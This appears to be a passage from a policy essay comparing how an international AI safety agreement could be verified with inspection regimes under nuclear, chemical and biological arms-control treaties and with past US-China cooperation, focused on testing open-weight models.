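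An agreement can leave its monitoring methods vague. The arms-control treaties never defined "national technical means", their term for each side's own monitoring methods. According to SIPRI, American negotiators usually explained this by saying that the Soviets wouldn't formally accept American spying from third countries, and Washington wouldn't accept any definition that excluded it. The vagueness proved useful because it let each side adopt new techniques without renegotiating. An AI agreement could likewise let inspectors choose how to look for faults, as long as it defines precisely which results count as a breach.

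### Missiles and the counting of objects

The INF Treaty covered all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian compliance, and the U.S. policy response* notes that the treaty did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional missiles. Inspectors therefore didn't have to work out what kind of warhead a missile carried. Any missile of a banned type that they found after the destruction deadline was a violation.

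Verification began with a data exchange, in which each side listed its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then counted the missiles, watched the owner destroy them, and could return to the old sites at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. Ifft reports that they inspected more than 100,000 road vehicles and 11,000 railcars there over 21 years under the INF and START treaties.

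New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the number of long-range missiles and bombers without banning them, so inspectors had to count them. Nitze had predicted in 1987 that a numerical limit would need more inspection than a ban. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the other side's declaration. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

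A file's hash resembles a missile's identifier and is harder to fake. But identifiers help inspectors count missiles only because each missile is in one place, whereas thousands of computers can hold files with the same hash. Destroying a missile also leaves its owner with one fewer, while deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

Open models avoid another problem that nuclear inspectors have faced. Inspectors have to measure an object to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal the warhead's design. Researchers have therefore worked on an "information barrier", a sealed device that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The sealed data centres proposed for checking AI training records use the same idea. Testers of an open model don't need an information barrier, because the developer has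 already published the weights.

The missile treaties worked well for what both sides had declared and less well for anything else. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) recounts that in 1990 East Germany announced it was scrapping its SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the INF Treaty had banned. Until then, Washington had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. None of the three had signed the treaty, so it wasn't clear that Moscow had broken it. A government's promise to control its own developers could leave a similar gap if one of them published a model through a subsidiary in a third country.

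A dispute over a new Russian missile later ended the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials raised their concerns repeatedly from 2013, and Russia denied any violation. The treaty's commission met in November 2016 and made no progress. The United States didn't publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, and left the treaty in 2019. The evidence came from American intelligence, which Russia could dismiss and the United States was reluctant to show in full. A complaint about an open model would start from a file that both governments have, so the accused government could at least check the claim.

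### Nuclear material and the problem of undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "significant" and "early enough" numerically. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency bases its target time for detection on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

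| Material a state might divert | Work still needed to make a weapon | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Spent reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Up to a year | One year |

Negotiators could apply this reasoning to AI by asking how much work it would take to seriously misuse a published model. If someone needs only an hour to remove the refusals, even a one-day target would be too slow. If criminals would have to find rare biological data, train the model on it and then learn laboratory techniques, a test result after one month could still be useful. This is another reason to value data filtering, which doesn't make misuse impossible but slows it down, giving governments more time to respond.

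The agency's way of counting doesn't carry over. Inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for" at a plant:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what a plant has and comparing it with what the plant should have. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 45, it should have 105. If inspectors find only 97, the missing 8 kilograms are a significant quantity. The same method can't detect the theft of an unpublished, unfiltered model, because a thief can copy the file and the developer will still have the original.

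Nuclear material is also rare, and making it requires large specialised plants. The nearest AI equivalent is the advanced chips that developers use to train large models, but fine-tuning needs so few of them that an agency would have to monitor ordinary offices and homes.

Even where the materials were rare, inspectors struggled to find what a state hadn't declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Ifft writes that they discovered its extent only when the 1991 Gulf War gave them wide access. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment.

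After the war, the opposite problem arose in Iraq. Inspectors had virtually unlimited access, yet they took years to convince people that the country had no Scud missiles left, even though a Scud is over ten metres long. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical Los Angeles Times article about the INF Treaty, had already raised the question of whether Washington would be reassured if inspectors found nothing, or would decide that the other side had hidden the evidence. An official who finds no dangerous biology in a rival's model should expect suspicious colleagues to think the rival has hidden it.

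Refusal of access is easier to deal with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation if a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could treat the refusal itself as a breach. Negotiators could apply this rule to the promise about training data and earlier tests, so that a developer that withheld test records it had agreed to produce would be in breach even if nobody learned what they contained.

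### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most complete set of inspection powers of any treaty discussed here. Its 193 members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations through routine inspections and keeps inspectors on site around the clock while a state destroys its weapons. According to SIPRI, member states finished destroying all declared stockpiles in 2023.

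Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors choose a few rooms at random.

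No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation still trains for them, and it has sent other missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. But practical preparations are incomplete, and 51 members had not said where an inspection team should enter their country.

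The United States and its allies bombed suspected chemical weapons facilities in Syria in April 2018, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why Washington hadn't asked for an inspection first. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist quoted there, argues that the Americans knew enough to send inspectors, since they knew enough to aim missiles at the buildings. Ifft thinks governments treat a challenge inspection as an accusation they must always avoid, and wants them to see it as an ordinary way to clear up doubts. A government that demands one also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

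Under New START, by contrast, the United States and Russia were both using their full quota of inspections every year by 2014. Neither had to accuse the other of anything, because the treaty entitled each to a fixed number of visits. If negotiators want access to a developer's training data or test records, they should therefore set a yearly quota and let the inspecting side pick the models. Two governments trying to protect a fragile dialogue would probably not use a right to investigate suspicious cases.

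Published weights mostly avoid this problem, because a state can test them without voicing suspicion and keep quiet if it finds nothing wrong.

Syria also shows how long a declaration can remain incomplete. It joined the convention in 2013, and by 2016 the OPCW appeared to have verified that its declared programme had been eliminated. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in late 2024, the new authorities began cooperating. In January 2026, inspectors visited a military base to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported in September that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014. Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but much of the proof came only after the government changed.

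Inspection also needs steady funding. In October, Gregory Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Testing open models costs far less than dismantling bombs, but a government that stopped funding the tests would soon lose the skilled staff who make the results credible.

### Whether biological weapons are the closest match

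The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole category of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

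Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Similar objections would come up if foreign inspectors asked to see an AI developer's training data.

Biological weapons are arguably the best comparison for AI safeguards. A missile has no peaceful use, but the same laboratory, equipment and bacteria can produce a vaccine or a weapon. A small team can do the work in an ordinary building, and knowledge matters most, so inspectors have nothing distinctive to count. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore has to base its rules on purpose, and it allows dangerous microbes if their type and quantity suit peaceful work. Hacking skills in AI models raise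 the same difficulty, because defenders need them too.

A published model can be inspected far more thoroughly than a pathogen laboratory. Soviet officials could keep outsiders out of the Sverdlovsk facility and lie about the deaths, but a developer that publishes its weights gives every government a complete working copy to test for years without entering the developer's country. If the promise concerns the model's behaviour, testers can check whether it answers agreed requests without having to establish anyone's purpose.

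The reply is convincing for the published model, but it doesn't cover the work that came before or the people who use the model afterwards. An official who wants to know whether a developer deleted a bad test result is in much the same position as a Western intelligence analyst studying Soviet laboratories in 1975, who had satellite photographs of the buildings but no reliable account of what happened inside. Foreign tests also can't identify a group that has downloaded a model and is planning an attack at home.

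The biological comparison also overstates a state's reasons to cheat. The Soviet government broke the convention because it wanted the weapons. A government gains no new weapon by letting a company publish a poorly protected model, because it can already use an unprotected version in private. Criminals could use the published model against that government's own citizens. The Los Angeles Times article argued that a lack of motive would do more than inspections to prevent cheating on the INF Treaty, and this seems even truer of misuse safeguards.

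Companies, however, have a motive to skimp on safeguards, which cost money, annoy some customers and delay releases while competitors catch up. The most likely breach is therefore that a hurried developer skips part of the work and its government doesn't look closely. Inspectors are more likely to catch this by running ordinary tests on every release than by searching a few models for elaborate deception. They would still need some deeper checks for the most capable models, where a government might gain more by hiding something.

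### What the United States and China have done together

Most experience with arms-control inspection comes from Washington and Moscow. China was never a party to the INF or START treaties, and no treaty has ever let American and Chinese inspectors examine each other's nuclear forces. Shih and colleagues therefore study past cooperation between the United States and China to learn what is and isn't possible in verifying AI. They present verification as a way to widen cooperation on risks that cross borders, and want the two countries to develop methods through research that both can trust.

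The United States and China have cooperated before to monitor the Soviet Union. After the United States lost its listening posts in Iran following the 1979 revolution, China agreed to host replacements in Xinjiang. American equipment there tracked Soviet missile tests, and the two governments shared the data. The arrangement worked because both feared the Soviet Union. Fear of criminals and terrorists might similarly give them a common interest in testing open models, although in this case each government would also be examining the other's products.

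In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting and keeping track of nuclear material, and demonstrated the techniques in Beijing in 1998. The work hadn't failed, but the exchanges ended the following year because a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. AI developers already accuse each other of copying models, so a joint testing programme could end the same way. Testing only published models would reduce that risk because neither side would hand over secrets.

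A later project went better. In 2017 and 2018, American and Chinese specialists worked with the IAEA to convert two small research reactors that China had supplied to Ghana and Nigeria. The reactors ran on weapons-grade uranium, which terrorists might have tried to steal, so the specialists switched them to safer fuel and returned the old fuel to China. As with open models, both governments wanted to keep something dangerous away from third parties. But the specialists could fly the uranium out and know it was gone, whereas nobody can collect every copy of a model.

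Cooperation has been harder where the two sides had no earlier relationship. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines the sharing of nuclear safety technology, such as the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without permission. Earlier contacts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate, while a lack of them hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing. RAND suggests that some engagement on AI now may be needed to make serious cooperation possible later, but warns that many AI safety technologies have other uses that could help a rival.

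*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001. China also left a defence telephone line unused during the 2022 crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the 2023 balloon incident. Messages on the AI incident channel agreed in September could also go unanswered if officials use it only in a crisis. Exchanging routine test results through it every month would give both sides some practice and let them notice an unanswered message long before an emergency.

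Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts at broader talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated disputes. A small group of engineers comparing results on one public model would have less to argue about than a delegation with instructions on Taiwan, tariffs and chips. Their work would also train people for later negotiations. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that future negotiators may lose the skills they need while arms control is stalled. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so fewer officials each year will have carried out or hosted an inspection.
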